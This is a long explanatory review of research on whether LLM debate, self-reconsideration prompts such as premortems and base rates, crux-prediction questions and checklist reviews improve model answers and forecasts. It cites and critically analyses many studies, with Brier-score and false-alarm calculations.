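Half of the answers changed after the debate, but 37 percent changed when each copy reconsidered alone. Without the second condition, a researcher might have credited the debate with all of the changes. Some of the changes made alone were a response to the wording of the request. In a separate test, GPT-4o changed 8.8 percent of its answers when asked to answer again and 16.7 percent when asked to reconsider.

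Reading the other copies' reasoning made individual answers more accurate but did not improve the majority vote. Compared with reconsidering alone, it changed 107 of the group's answers from wrong to right and 107 from right to wrong. It also used 57 percent more tokens, the units of text that models process, so the extra money spent on debate was wasted if only the group's final answer matters.

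The 37 percent figure applies only to GPT-4o on questions where its copies disagreed. When other models reconsidered alone on the same benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12 percent of its answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74 percent.

*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) also compared models that debated with models that revised their answers alone. On a set of hard knowledge questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 66.7 percent alone and 60.7 percent after a debate. On hard arithmetic, Llama-3.1-8B scored 41.0 percent alone and 39.3 percent after a debate, a difference that could be due to chance. Every procedure with several rounds scored higher than a single answer, including one that gave the models noise instead of each other's arguments.

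In a test of 23 small models, *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) compared debates among three models over three rounds with a vote among nine independent answers. Debate beat a single answer by 3.3 to 6.6 percentage points on three of four tasks, while the fourth was too easy to leave much room for improvement. But the vote did at least as well as debate with the same number of answers, and won by 2.3 points on common-sense questions. Debate also processed 3.4 times as many tokens in total, because the models had to reread a growing transcript.

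However, the debate method in *Remember and Reweight* (2026) was more accurate on average than a vote among nine answers with all three models tested. The method gives models a memory of past experience and takes their confidence into account, and the memory may have supplied something the voters lacked. The comparison also matched the number of model calls, which favors debate if each call has to include what the others wrote. The result supports this particular method, but it doesn't show that the debate itself caused the improvement.

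### What one round of debate can destroy

Disagreement is useful even when it doesn't change any answers, because it shows which ones to check first. Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, had seven models from seven providers judge whether 600 computer programs were correct. They first voted without seeing each other's verdicts. The majority was right on 65 percent of the programs where the vote split four to three, and on 86 percent of the rest.

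The judges then saw each other's verdicts and short extracts of the reasoning, and voted again. Unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5 to 95.2 percent of the 291 programs that Shu could follow through every round, but accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. By the third round every wrong verdict was unanimous, although at least one judge had dissented from about two thirds of them at the start.

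Only 11.8 percent of individual verdicts changed in Shu's first round, which seems consistent with Qian's finding that models rarely change their answers. With seven judges, that is less than one change per program on average. Nearly all the changes were towards the majority, so they removed most of the dissent.

Persuasion explains little of the rise in unanimity. Shu repeated the second vote with less information each time and measured how much of the rise remained. When judges saw the real verdicts without any reasoning, 91.5 percent remained. When they saw no other verdicts and just looked again, 79.6 percent did. Even random verdicts with stock justifications produced 69 percent of the rise.

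Shu also tested whether an outside check could still correct the group. The check ran a fifth of the available tests on each program and replaced one judge's vote with the result. This corrected the majority in 8 of 2,037 possible substitutions before the debate and never after it. The eight corrections involved only two programs, so the check had little effect even before the debate. The loss of dissent as a warning sign is the more important result.

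The 291 programs were easier than average because Shu had to drop every program on which at least one judge gave an answer the software couldn't read, and this happened most often on disputed programs. Most of the unreadable answers came from a single judge, and the pattern was much the same without that judge. The exact figures may not apply to harder cases, but the practical advice is sound. A developer should record the first, independent votes and run any outside checks before the models see each other's answers or take a second look.

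### When the dissenter knows something

A dissenter with the right answer can make a model much less likely to go along with a wrong one. *Not Just RLHF* (2026) tested a model under pressure from other agents that gave a wrong answer. In one setup, where the agents' messages looked like the output of software tools, the model went along with three wrong agents 97.75 percent of the time. When one of the three argued for the right answer instead, the rate fell to 44.25 percent.

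The dissenter hardly needed an argument to be effective. The model went along with the wrong answer 55.25 percent of the time when the dissenter just stated the right one, and 67.5 percent of the time when the dissenter gave weak arguments for it, so weak arguments were worse than none. Part of the improvement may have come from having two wrong agents instead of three, but the content of the dissent clearly mattered.

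On a yes-or-no question, a devil's advocate who opposes the majority is right only when the majority is wrong. If the model responds mainly to the advocate's answer and little to its argument, the advocate could do as much harm when the majority is right as good when it is wrong. If the majority is right 90 percent of the time, the harmful case comes up nine times as often.

One correct dissenter may also not be enough to lead a model to the right answer. Hao and colleagues used the answer key to control how many of four other copies gave GPT-4o the right answer. Its accuracy rose only from 5.6 percent when no copy was right to 14.0 percent when one was right and three were wrong, but it reached 61.2 percent with two right and 89.2 percent with three.

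Mixing different models may help, since they are less likely to share blind spots. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, mixed teams overturned 63.7 percent of the wrong majorities they started with, compared with 42.9 percent for teams of identical models. Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, had teams solve logic puzzles about who was lying. They found that the strength and variety of the models mattered most, while changing the order of discussion or letting models see each other's confidence helped little. Pressure from a majority also made models less likely to correct it. Qian's mixed pairs, however, disagreed more openly than identical ones but were hardly more likely to change their answers. Variety probably matters more when some models can solve a problem that others can't, and a survey of opinions has no such problems.

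Giving each model different information is not enough either, because the models have to share it. Li and colleagues turned the hidden-profile idea into a benchmark of 65 tasks for groups of models. Across 15 models, groups with the facts divided among them reached 30.1 percent accuracy after discussion, while single models with all the facts reached 80.7 percent. GPT-4.1 could solve most of the tasks with all the facts but not with only its share, so a large gap before discussion was guaranteed. Discussion could have closed that gap but mostly didn't, and larger groups did worse than smaller ones.

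The models could use a fact once somebody had mentioned it, but they did not consider what the others might know and had not yet mentioned. A structured protocol for sharing information improved the results substantially. An order to disagree might not, because a crucial fact doesn't always look like an objection. In the evacuation task, one member knows only that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town. If the group favours East Town and that member has to argue against it, the truck seems like a reason to choose East Town.

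## Questions meant to make a forecaster reconsider

A devil's advocate has to attack the favoured answer even when it is sound. A gentler method is to ask whoever gave the answer a question they can't answer well without going back to the evidence, such as "What would you expect to see if you were wrong?" This leaves open whether the answer should change. Psychologists have tested such questions mostly on forecasts and other uncertain judgments, where people give a probability and can therefore adjust it slightly.

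### Four devices

Suppose the bookshop owner moves the tills back to the front on 1 February and gives a 90 percent chance that weekly sales will pass 450 by the end of March.

To consider the opposite, the owner would ask why sales might stay below 450. This question is meant to counter confirmation bias, since people often don't notice that the evidence for the outcome they have in mind would also fit the other outcome. Telling them to be fair does little, because most people think they already are. A question about the opposite outcome gives them something specific to do.

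In a premortem, the owner would imagine that it is 1 April and sales are stuck at 400, then explain why. The psychologist Gary Klein developed the method for project teams. In theory, treating the failure as a fact helps people think of more concrete causes than asking what might go wrong. It also lets team members raise doubts without looking disloyal, because their manager has told everyone to explain a failure. A model reviewing its own forecast doesn't have that social pressure, so it can gain at most the first benefit.

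To start from a base rate, the owner would first check how often similar cases turned out that way. If sales had passed 450 by the end of March in three of the last ten years, the owner would start at 30 percent and then adjust for the tills. *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* (Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues, 2024) gives one explanation of why this helps: people may put too much weight on the details of the case in front of them, and starting from past cases forces them to make a first estimate without those details. The hard part is choosing the cases, because this shop's last ten springs and other shops that moved their tills could give very different rates.

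The owner could also list reasons why sales will pass 450 and reasons why they won't. People seem to base their confidence partly on how many supporting reasons they can think of, and those come to mind more easily once they have picked an answer. Writing down the opposing reasons should correct for that.

Developers often put several of these questions into one prompt. The forecasting template in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025), adapted from one used on the forecasting platform Metaculus, asks the model for the outcome if nothing changes, a scenario that ends in No and a scenario that ends in Yes. The model then explains why its forecast isn't higher or lower, and what would have to be true for the forecast to change.

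### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of how good such forecasts are is the Brier score. For each forecast, take the gap between the probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Square the gap, then average over all *N* forecasts:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ(*p* − *o*)²

Suppose a forecaster gives a bill an 80 percent chance of passing, and it passes, and gives a strike a 30 percent chance of happening, and it doesn't. The squared gaps between forecast and outcome are 0.04 and 0.09, so the score is their average, 0.065. If the strike had happened, its squared gap would have been 0.49 and the score 0.265. A perfect score is 0, the worst possible is 1, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25.

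A review can improve a forecaster's Brier score without changing which outcome the forecaster thinks is likelier. Suppose a forecaster is 90 percent sure of every prediction, but only 70 percent of them come true. If a review lowers the forecaster's confidence to 70 percent, the score improves from 0.25 to 0.21. But if 95 percent of the predictions come true, the same drop in confidence worsens the score from 0.05 to 0.11. Evidence that a question made people less confident therefore doesn't show that it made their forecasts better.

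### Considering the opposite, and overdoing it

The experiments that gave the "consider the opposite" strategy its name measured bias rather than accuracy. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) had students with firm views on capital punishment read two studies of whether it deters murder, one on each side. People in this situation usually find the study they agree with more convincing and come away with stronger views. Telling students to be as objective as possible didn't prevent this, but they avoided it when told to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had found the opposite. A second experiment found a similar benefit when people chose questions to test a first impression of somebody's personality.

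Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) found that writing down reasons against an answer improves calibration. Their participants answered two-option general knowledge questions and said how sure they were. Listing reasons for and against both options before choosing brought their confidence closer to their accuracy. In a second experiment, people chose an answer first and then wrote one reason for it, one against it, or one of each. Only writing a reason against it helped. Because they had already chosen, the exercise could only affect how sure they were of their answers.

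Asking for ten counterarguments instead of one can backfire, as Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) found when they studied hindsight bias, the tendency to think that whatever happened was likely all along. Participants read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas, learned how it ended, and listed either two or ten ways it could have ended differently. Those who had to list ten became more convinced that the real outcome had been likely. Ten alternatives are hard to think of, and people seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that there weren't many.

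A model can write ten objections about as easily as two, so it may well avoid this trap. But it also misses what an expert learns about a forecast by struggling to think of a third good reason against it. A model's list of ten reasons is informative only if something checks whether the reasons are good.

### The premortem's thin record

Klein wrote in 2007 that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30 percent better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes. He cited a 1989 paper by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, but it doesn't support the word "correctly", because they asked people to explain made-up events, which have no correct reasons. People did produce more reasons when told to treat the event as certain, but whether the event was set in the past or the future made little difference.

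Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) compared the premortem with other ways of criticising a plan. Their 178 participants read a university's plan for a flu epidemic and rated how confident they were in it. Some then did a premortem, while others wrote a general critique, listed pros and cons, or listed only cons. The premortem reduced confidence the most. This is reasonable evidence that a premortem makes people more doubtful than listing cons does, but it doesn't show whether their doubts were justified, because nobody found out how well the plan would have worked.

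### An hour of training

The best human evidence on accuracy comes from the Good Judgment Project, which entered thousands of volunteers in forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. The project randomly assigned some forecasters to a tutorial that took less than an hour. Over four years of tournaments, their Brier scores on real questions about world politics were 6 to 11 percent better than those of forecasters without the tutorial (Chang, Chen, Mellers and Tetlock, 2016).

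The tutorial taught people to start from comparison cases (the base-rate method), average several estimates, update in response to news, use statistical models and study their past mistakes. The experiment tested these methods together, so it can't show how much the base rates contributed. Its forecasters could also read the news and revise their forecasts for months, which a model answering once from memory can't do.

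Besides training, the project improved accuracy by putting some forecasters in teams and later gathering the top 2 percent, known as superforecasters, into elite teams. The 6 to 11 percent gain comes from comparing trained with untrained forecasters, so it is much smaller than the advantage superforecasters had over ordinary volunteers.

In *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts* (2025), Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues tested a single 40-minute training session on 116 students and on analysts who estimate the risk of floods, pandemics and wars for a European government. The 56 analysts with usable answers were more than half of all those who do this work in that country. The session began with a short lecture on biases, and the group then worked through a case based on the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, in which engineers had looked too narrowly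 at the evidence.

Participants took tests of confirmation bias just before and just after the session. In one kind of puzzle, they chose which cards to turn over to test a rule. Analysts chose biased answers less often than students, and both groups improved afterward. The analysts still gave biased answers to more than a third of the items.

The study had no untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice on similar puzzles. Half the participants took the two sets of questions in the opposite order, which rules out an easier second set as the explanation, but not practice. The researchers tested participants on puzzles half an hour after a lecture and did not score any forecasts, so their claim of "considerable benefits to national risk analysis" goes well beyond their evidence.

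| Research | Device | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lord and colleagues | Considering the opposite | Bias in judging evidence | Less bias |
| Koriat and colleagues | Reasons against an answer | Calibration | Better |
| Sanna and colleagues | Ten alternative outcomes | Hindsight bias | More bias |
| Veinott and colleagues | Premortem | Confidence in a plan | Lower |
| Chang and colleagues | Tutorial that included base rates | Forecast accuracy | 6 to 11 percent better |
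| Heerma van Voss and colleagues | Lecture and group exercise | Confirmation bias on puzzles | Less bias, with no untrained group |

### An early failure with a model

Pratt and colleagues turned advice given to human forecasters into prompts for PaLM 2, a Google model whose training data ended in July 2022. The model forecast 78 events from a prediction market run among Google employees. Its Brier score was 0.122 with a plain prompt that asked only for a probability. The score worsened to 0.156 when the model was told to consider base rates first, and to 0.155 when it was told to argue both sides. The plain prompt also scored best on a second set of events.

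Pratt and colleagues suspected that the plain prompt had scored well by luck. PaLM 2 tended to give low probabilities, and most of the events didn't happen. When they also asked about the opposite of each event, the average probabilities for the events and their opposites added up to only about 86 percent. Prompts that made the model reason tended to raise its forecasts, which would hurt its score even if its analysis of the events was no worse.

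That explanation fits the both-sides prompt but not the base-rate one. The base-rate prompt worsened the score from 0.341 to 0.455 on events that happened and barely changed it on events that didn't. If the prompt had raised all the forecasts, the model would have done better on the events that happened. Instead, it seems to have become even more doubtful about them. This is a familiar danger with base rates. Most product launches slip, for example, but a forecaster who knows that a particular product is nearly finished should move well away from the base rate.

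### Thirty-eight prompts on four models

*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough test. Two of its four authors, Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, had led the Good Judgment Project. The study tested 38 prompts on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 405B, all from 2024. Each model answered 100 yes-or-no questions that resolved in December 2024, after its training data ended. One question asked whether the company X would declare bankruptcy that year, and another whether a French weather station would be warmer on 15 December than on 8 December.

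One of the 38 prompts was a control that asked only for a probability. The others added to it or reworded it. The self-critique prompt told the model to explain its reasoning, then "review your response to identify any potential errors or omissions" and revise if it found a mistake. The base-rate prompt asked for "the historical frequency of similar events" as a starting point. The frequency-based reasoning prompt asked, "Out of 100 similar cases, in how many would the event occur?"

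For every question and model, the researchers subtracted the control prompt's Brier score from the other prompt's, so a negative number means an improvement. Their preregistered main analysis accounted for how hard each question was and how good each model was. A simpler analysis averaged the score differences.

| Prompt | Change, main analysis | Change, simpler analysis | Average forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
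| Frequency-based reasoning | −0.014 | −0.019 | 42.7% |
| Base rate first | −0.011 | −0.016 | 42.8% |
| Chain of thought (reason step by step) | −0.011 | −0.016 | 43.5% |
| Pros and cons | −0.009 | −0.014 | 44.8% |
| Premortem | −0.008 | −0.013 | 46.9% |
| Echo (repeat the question) | −0.006 | −0.011 | 44.6% |
| Take a deep breath | −0.005 | −0.009 | 44.7% |
| Self-critique | −0.004 | −0.009 | 42.9% |
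| Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 | +0.025 | 47.6% |
| Propose, evaluate, select | +0.033 | +0.028 | 47.0% |

With 37 prompts to compare with the control, about two would look significant at the usual 5 percent level even if none of them had any effect. Schoenegger and colleagues guarded against this with the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and sets stricter thresholds for the smaller ones. The third smallest of 37, for instance, has to be below about 0.004 instead of 0.05, unless a larger p-value passes its own threshold.

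In the main analysis, only two prompts differed significantly from the control after this correction, and both made forecasts worse. One, Bayesian reasoning, was an instruction to start from a prior probability and update it with each new piece of information. The other, propose-evaluate-select, was an instruction to generate five candidate answers, weigh each and choose the best. Neither self-critique nor the premortem had a significant effect. The two base-rate prompts and step-back, an instruction to begin by stating a general principle, beat the control only in the simpler analysis.

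The published table for the main analysis seems to correct the p-values twice. Frequency-based reasoning has a z-score of −2.563, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.01. The table lists 0.128 as the uncorrected value and 0.774 as the corrected one, but 0.128 is exactly what one round of correction produces. The other rows follow the same pattern. Correcting only once does not change the conclusion, but it makes the evidence for the better prompts look stronger than 0.774 suggests.

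The models' average Brier scores were between 0.208 and 0.227, so an improvement of 0.014 is about 6 percent, roughly the low end of what the Good Judgment Project's tutorial achieved. A hundred questions are too few to detect an improvement that small reliably after correction for 37 comparisons. For the premortem, the data are compatible with anything from an improvement of 0.019 to a slight worsening. The study is good evidence that no short prompt greatly improves a model's forecasts, but it can't rule out gains as large as those people got from training.

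The better evidence against self-critique in particular is that it did no better than telling the model to take a deep breath, and slightly worse than having it repeat the question, though neither of those prompts asks for criticism. Comparing prompts with one another is also fairer than comparing each with the control, because bad luck in the control's forecasts would make all 37 other prompts look better.

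### Why a few prompts stood out

The control prompt was only a request for a number, while many of the other prompts made the model write something first. Telling the model to reason step by step improved the score by 0.011, as much as starting from a base rate did and more than the premortem or self-critique. So even if those gains are real, the structured prompts may have helped only by giving the model a chance to reason before answering.

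Some prompts may also have just led the models to give lower probabilities. Across the 37 prompts, the correlation between the average forecast and the change in Brier score is about 0.66, so prompts with lower average forecasts tended to score better. If most of the questions resolved No, as they often do in forecasting collections, lowering every forecast would help. The base-rate prompts may have worked partly this way. But better reasoning about rare events would also lower forecasts, so the correlation doesn't show which happened.

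The harmful prompts also all ask for several estimates. Bayesian reasoning asks for a new probability after each piece of information, and propose-evaluate-select asks for five answers. Prompts that split a question into component events or estimates also did slightly worse than the control, although splitting it by time period did slightly better. PaLM 2's worst result also came from breaking an event into steps. Each extra estimate is another chance to make an error, and a model that treats related facts as independent will count the same evidence more than once. Double counting would push forecasts away from 50 percent, and the Bayesian prompt's forecasts were the furthest from it, at 20 points on average compared with 13 for the control.

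The test of the premortem wasn't ideal. The prompt asked the model to imagine that "It's one year from now", although the questions resolved within weeks. It also asked for both a success and a failure, which is closer to considering both sides than to Klein's method. And a premortem can't help much with a question about the temperature in central France next Sunday when the model has no weather forecast to consult.

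### Combining the best prompts

Schoenegger and colleagues then tried 18 longer prompts on the same 100 questions, and added OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o1-mini to the four models from the first study. Some combined that study's most successful prompts. Others came from published research or from tools that OpenAI and Anthropic offer for writing prompts.

None of the prompts significantly improved on the control in the main analysis. The best, which combined all the successful prompts based on research with people, lowered the Brier score by 0.009. In the simpler analysis, six prompts beat the control before the correction and none did after it. One prompt, written by superforecasters, was significantly worse than the control in the main analysis, raising the Brier score by 0.023. It asked the model to think of two or three related statements, estimate how each would change the odds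 if true, and combine the results.

The combined prompts are a useful check on the first study. Starting from a base rate and reasoning step by step had each improved the score by 0.011, but combining them changed it by 0.000. The premortem and a similar exercise in imagining scenarios had improved it by 0.008 and 0.007, but combining them worsened it by 0.004. The second study had two more models, which may explain part of the difference. Still, the combined prompts had an unfair advantage, since the researchers had chosen their components by how well they did on the same questions. Their failure to improve the score despite this advantage makes it likely that some of the earlier gains were luck.

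### Newer models

Models have become much better forecasters since then. A July 2026 report by the Forecasting Research Institute concluded that they had probably matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the source of Schoenegger and colleagues' questions. A technique that didn't help GPT-4o could in principle help a model better able to use it. No test as broad as Schoenegger and colleagues' seems to exist for 2026 models.

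The closest test is a smaller one by Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* Models read the plans for economics experiments and predicted the size of the effects, across 1,459 questions from 36 papers. The results came out after the models' knowledge cut-off dates, so the models should not have seen them in training. Vivalt compared the ordinary prompt with two alternatives, one that had the model consider relevant literature as a reference class and one that had it consider a mixture of scenarios. Neither alternative consistently improved accuracy across the models, which included GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5.

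Because these forecasts were numbers, Vivalt scored them by their squared distance from the reported effect instead of by Brier score. The error also varied by chance. When the models answered the same prompts again, Fable 5's average squared error fell by 8 percent, while GPT-5.1's rose by 10 percent. A prompt would have to reduce error by noticeably more than that to be worth adopting. Changing the model made a clearer difference, with GPT-6 Astra's error 29 percent lower than GPT-5.1's on the most recent papers.

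Vivalt's results also suggest that base rates alone predict less well than forecasts that consider the specific case. Using the other papers' average effect as the prediction, a very crude base rate, gave an error of 0.035 on the recent papers, compared with 0.021 for GPT-6 Astra. A narrower comparison class would do better, but the details of each study clearly improved the models' predictions a lot.

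More thinking without any set questions may help the strongest models. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) varied how long models reasoned before predicting results, and measured how much of the variation in the results their predictions explained. From the lowest to the highest reasoning setting, the share explained rose from 35 to 49 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and from 28 to 38 percent for GPT-6 Astra, but hardly changed for Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3. The benefit isn't reliable even among strong models. When Vivalt cut the reasoning setting and the length limit, errors on the recent papers rose by about 9 percent for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, but fell slightly for Opus 4.6 and Fable 5. A fair test of a premortem on these models would compare it with the same amount of reasoning without set questions.

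### Whether reasoning hardens first impressions

All four devices assume that a forecaster who thinks again may move in either direction. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models do. The test relies on the martingale property of rational beliefs, which means that you shouldn't be able to predict which way your own mind will change. If you are 70 percent sure now and expect to be 80 percent sure after thinking it over, you should already be 80 percent sure.

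To compute the score, the researchers fit a straight line to many questions:

change in belief = β₀ + β₁ × starting belief + error

The Martingale Score is the slope, β₁, and should be zero. A positive score means that beliefs that start high tend to rise relative to those that start low, so the reasoning reinforces the model's initial belief. With a score of 0.075, a belief that starts at 90 percent rises 6 percentage points more, on average, than one that starts at 10 percent.

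Six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, reasoned step by step about future events, contested opinions from an online forum, and whether a conference would accept a research paper. They were given no special instructions, told to think critically, or told to stick to their first view. The score was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, question type and instruction. For forecasts, models with higher scores also tended to have worse Brier scores.

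Instructions to think critically made little difference. Across all the tasks, including some in which models debated copies of themselves, the average score was 0.072 with the instructions and 0.075 without. They seemed to help more on forecasts alone, lowering the average from 0.031 to 0.018 when models reasoned step by step, but almost all of that drop came from Gemini 2.0 Flash. GPT-4o became more entrenched, and its score rose from 0.002 to 0.016.

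The score can't detect plain stubbornness, because a model that never changed its mind would get a perfect score of zero. The score could also be positive when there is no entrenchment, because of how the researchers measured beliefs. A second model read each stage of the reasoning and estimated how strongly the first model believed its answer. If the first model is 80 percent sure throughout but opens cautiously, the second model may put its early belief at 60 percent and its final belief at 80. That would count as entrenchment, although only the tone changed.

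He and colleagues say that belief entrenchment harms accuracy, but their evidence is a correlation across setups, and a weak forecaster could be both entrenched and inaccurate for other reasons. The more secure finding is that telling a model to challenge its first view doesn't reliably make it do so. The models tested are from 2024 and early 2025, and the study contains little about models trained to reason at length.

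### Naming what would change the forecast

"What would change your mind?" is one of the most common reconsideration questions, and it assumes that the forecaster knows the answer. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) tests that assumption. A crux is a question whose answer could change the conclusion. For the bookshop, one crux might be whether sales normally recover by March anyway.

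The researchers had models predict the winners of 59 college basketball games. For each game, a model read scouting reports on both teams and listed the questions it predicted would decide the forecast. It then made nine separate forecasts from the same reports. The researchers compared the forecasts in pairs to find the questions on which the model's reasoning had differed, and treated those as the real cruxes.

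The researchers compared the predicted and real cruxes by taking up to 25 of each, grouping those with roughly the same meaning, and counting the groups that contained both kinds. Only 13.4 percent did. When they shuffled the "predicted" and "real" labels among the same cruxes, the figure was 39.2 percent. On 15 questions from Metaculus, it was 39.9 percent with the original labels and 70.9 percent with shuffled ones.

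Scoring below a random shuffle is less bad than it sounds, because shuffling sets a high standard. It shows how much two lists would overlap if both came from the same pool of questions. The result means the models listed a different sort of question from the ones that actually divided their forecasts. Before Iowa State's game against Kentucky, for example, the model asked whether free throws would be decisive, but one of the real cruxes was whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game.

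Some of that difference comes from the instructions. The method for finding real cruxes targeted checkable facts, whereas the first prompt also allowed questions about how the game would go. Asking for more specific predictions narrowed the gap by about a third, but only because the shuffled figure fell while the overlap stayed at about 17 percent.

Real cruxes aren't necessarily the questions that matter most. A model's forecasts might differ over something trivial and agree on a mistaken assumption that decides the outcome. Reber and colleagues counted every crux equally and mostly used small models. They mention another test, CruxBench, which scores a model's chosen question by how far the answer moves a prediction market. The best model scored 0.016 bits, compared with 0.007 for picking a moment at random. Learning the result of a fair coin toss would be worth one bit.

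A model's written explanation of its forecast may not reveal the cruxes either. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) removed one news article at a time from the material given to a small forecasting model and measured how much its probability and its written reasoning changed. Across 1,303 removals, the two changes were only weakly correlated (0.215). The measure of change in the reasoning was crude, since it compared words and strings of characters, and a single altered figure can matter more than a rewritten paragraph. Still, an article can change the forecast without changing the explanation much.

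Asking for cruxes after a forecast worked better than asking before, but questions drawn from a single finished forecast did no better than a shuffled baseline. In the basketball games, they overlapped with the real cruxes 18.8 percent of the time, against 25.1 percent for the baseline, and on Metaculus the two did about equally well. A single forecast also missed many of the questions on which other forecasts differed. A developer who wants to know what a forecast depends on should therefore run the forecast several times and look for the assumptions that change, instead of adding "what would change your mind?" to the prompt and trusting the reply.

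## Breaking a review into checklist items

A checklist sets out in advance what a good answer needs, and the reviewer checks one requirement at a time. Each of these small questions is easier to answer than a broad one such as "What would change your mind?", which leaves the reviewer to work out where the draft might be wrong. But every extra question is another chance to object to something correct, and the checklist won't cover faults its author didn't think of.

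### How a checklist review runs

Suppose a user asks for exactly three bullet points about Paris, without the word "travel". The draft has three bullet points about Paris, but one recommends travel by metro. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) uses this request to illustrate good and bad checklist items. A suitable checklist has three items: are there exactly three bullet points, is each about Paris, and is the word "travel" absent? The reviewer answers yes, yes and no. A program combines the answers, and the model then receives the draft with the failed item and rewrites the bullet point that contains the word.

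The program can combine the answers in several ways. The draft meets two of its three requirements, so it scores 67 percent if the answers are averaged but fails if every answer has to be yes. An average is useful for choosing between two imperfect drafts, but it is a poor way to decide whether a draft is finished, because a user who set three conditions presumably wanted all three.

A weighted rubric gives some items more points than others. If advice about a medicine meets seven requirements on tone and layout but gives the wrong dose, it scores 88 percent with equal weights. It scores 41 percent if the dose is worth ten points and the other items one each. A gate caps the score when an essential item fails. *RubricRefine* (LeVine, Evers and colleagues, 2026) uses gates to mark programs out of ten, so a program that leaves out an essential step stays near the bottom of the scale. The choice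 of rule matters because good answers to the items don't guarantee a good verdict. Analysts who used ACH rated the evidence better than the control group did, but they didn't reach better conclusions.

A fixed checklist, with the same items for every task, can be written carefully and improved over time, but it can't include anything specific to the request. A model can instead read the request and write a new list. *TICK*, a 2024 method that the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes, does this and then uses the checklist answers to guide revisions. Human raters who received its lists also agreed with each other more. But nobody checks a generated list before the model uses it, and a model that misread the request when writing the draft may misread it again when writing the list.

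### Faulty items

Dash and colleagues name four common faults in generated lists. The table applies them to the request about Paris.

| Fault | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Bundling several tests | "Does it mention Paris and have three bullet points?" | A "no" doesn't show which half failed |
| Splitting one test too finely | Separate items for the first, second and third bullet points, and for the absence of a fourth | The number of bullet points dominates the average |
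| Adding an irrelevant criterion | "Is it engaging?" | The reviewer objects to a draft that did what the user asked |
| Omitting a requirement | No item about the word "travel" | The fault goes unnoticed |

Splitting checklist items too finely changes the score. If a checklist has four items about the number of bullet points, one about Paris and one about "travel", a draft with three bullet points on travel in Rome would score 67 percent.

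*RubricBench* (2026), a benchmark for generated rubrics, guarded against such faults by having two people write each list independently. A senior reviewer merged the two versions and kept only the items both supported. *RubricBench* then cut overlapping items and made sure each remaining one came from the user's request.

Another way to find bad items is to have two reviewers apply the list to the same text and see where they disagree. *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (2026) did this with people and language models, on a checklist for judging published studies. It traced many disagreements to vague wording and to items that combined two questions, then revised those items with advice from eight experts. Agreement shows that an item is clear, but reviewers can also agree on items that aren't worth including, such as whether a draft contains a semicolon.

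Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, measured how finely to divide a checklist. They split past reviews of machine-learning papers into individual criticisms, grouped similar ones, and turned each group into an item. An item could be as broad as whether a paper compares adequately with earlier methods, or as narrow as whether it reports results on three named datasets.

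For each version of the list, they measured how often a criticism by one reviewer fell under an item that another reviewer of the same paper also raised. They then subtracted the same figure for reviewers of different papers, because two reviewers will often "agree" on an item vague enough to fit any paper. With 100 items, the figures were 16.2 and 6.1 percent, about 10 points apart. With 6,000 items, the difference was under 2 points, because two reviewers rarely raised the same narrow point. A list of 50 items did almost as well as one of 100, so the exact number probably doesn't matter much.

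### What extra questions cost

Suppose a checklist has eight items, and the reviewer wrongly answers no to 5 percent of the items that a draft meets. If these mistakes are independent, a draft that meets all eight items passes the review with probability 0.95⁸, or about 66 percent. The review therefore raises at least one false alarm on about 34 percent of such drafts.

Now suppose that 10 percent of answers are wrong and the reviewer flags 72 percent of those. Out of 1,000 answers, it flags 72 of the 100 wrong ones and 303 of the 900 right ones. Only 72 of the 375 flagged answers are wrong, or about one in five. With a single item and the same detection rate, the figure would be 62 percent, and with twenty items it would be 11 percent. (A longer list would usually catch more errors too, which this calculation leaves out.)

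A false alarm does harm only if the model acts on it. If revision repairs half of the 72 wrong answers that the reviewer flagged, it corrects 36 answers. The review then lowers accuracy if revision spoils more than 36 of the 303 right answers that the reviewer flagged, or about 12 percent.

A false objection rate of five percent per item may be optimistic. Dash and colleagues tested two judge models on requirements that a program could also check, such as length limits and forbidden words. The judges caught about 72 percent of the failed requirements, but they also rejected 13 to 14 percent of those the response had met. At a rate of 13 percent, a judge checking eight independent items would wrongly reject at least one in about two thirds of sound answers.

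The judges did even worse in that test when asked a single overall question, whether the whole response followed its instructions. They rejected about half of the responses that the program passed. Some of those rejections were defensible. Dash and colleagues give the example of a request for two science fiction books. The program checks only the number of books and the closing phrase, but a judge might reject *1984* as political fiction.

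Items on real lists overlap, so errors on them tend to occur together. In the extreme case, one misreading of the draft makes the reviewer answer no to all eight items. The review then flags only 5 percent of sound answers, and 62 percent of flagged answers are wrong, just as with a single item. Most lists will fall somewhere between this extreme and fully independent errors.

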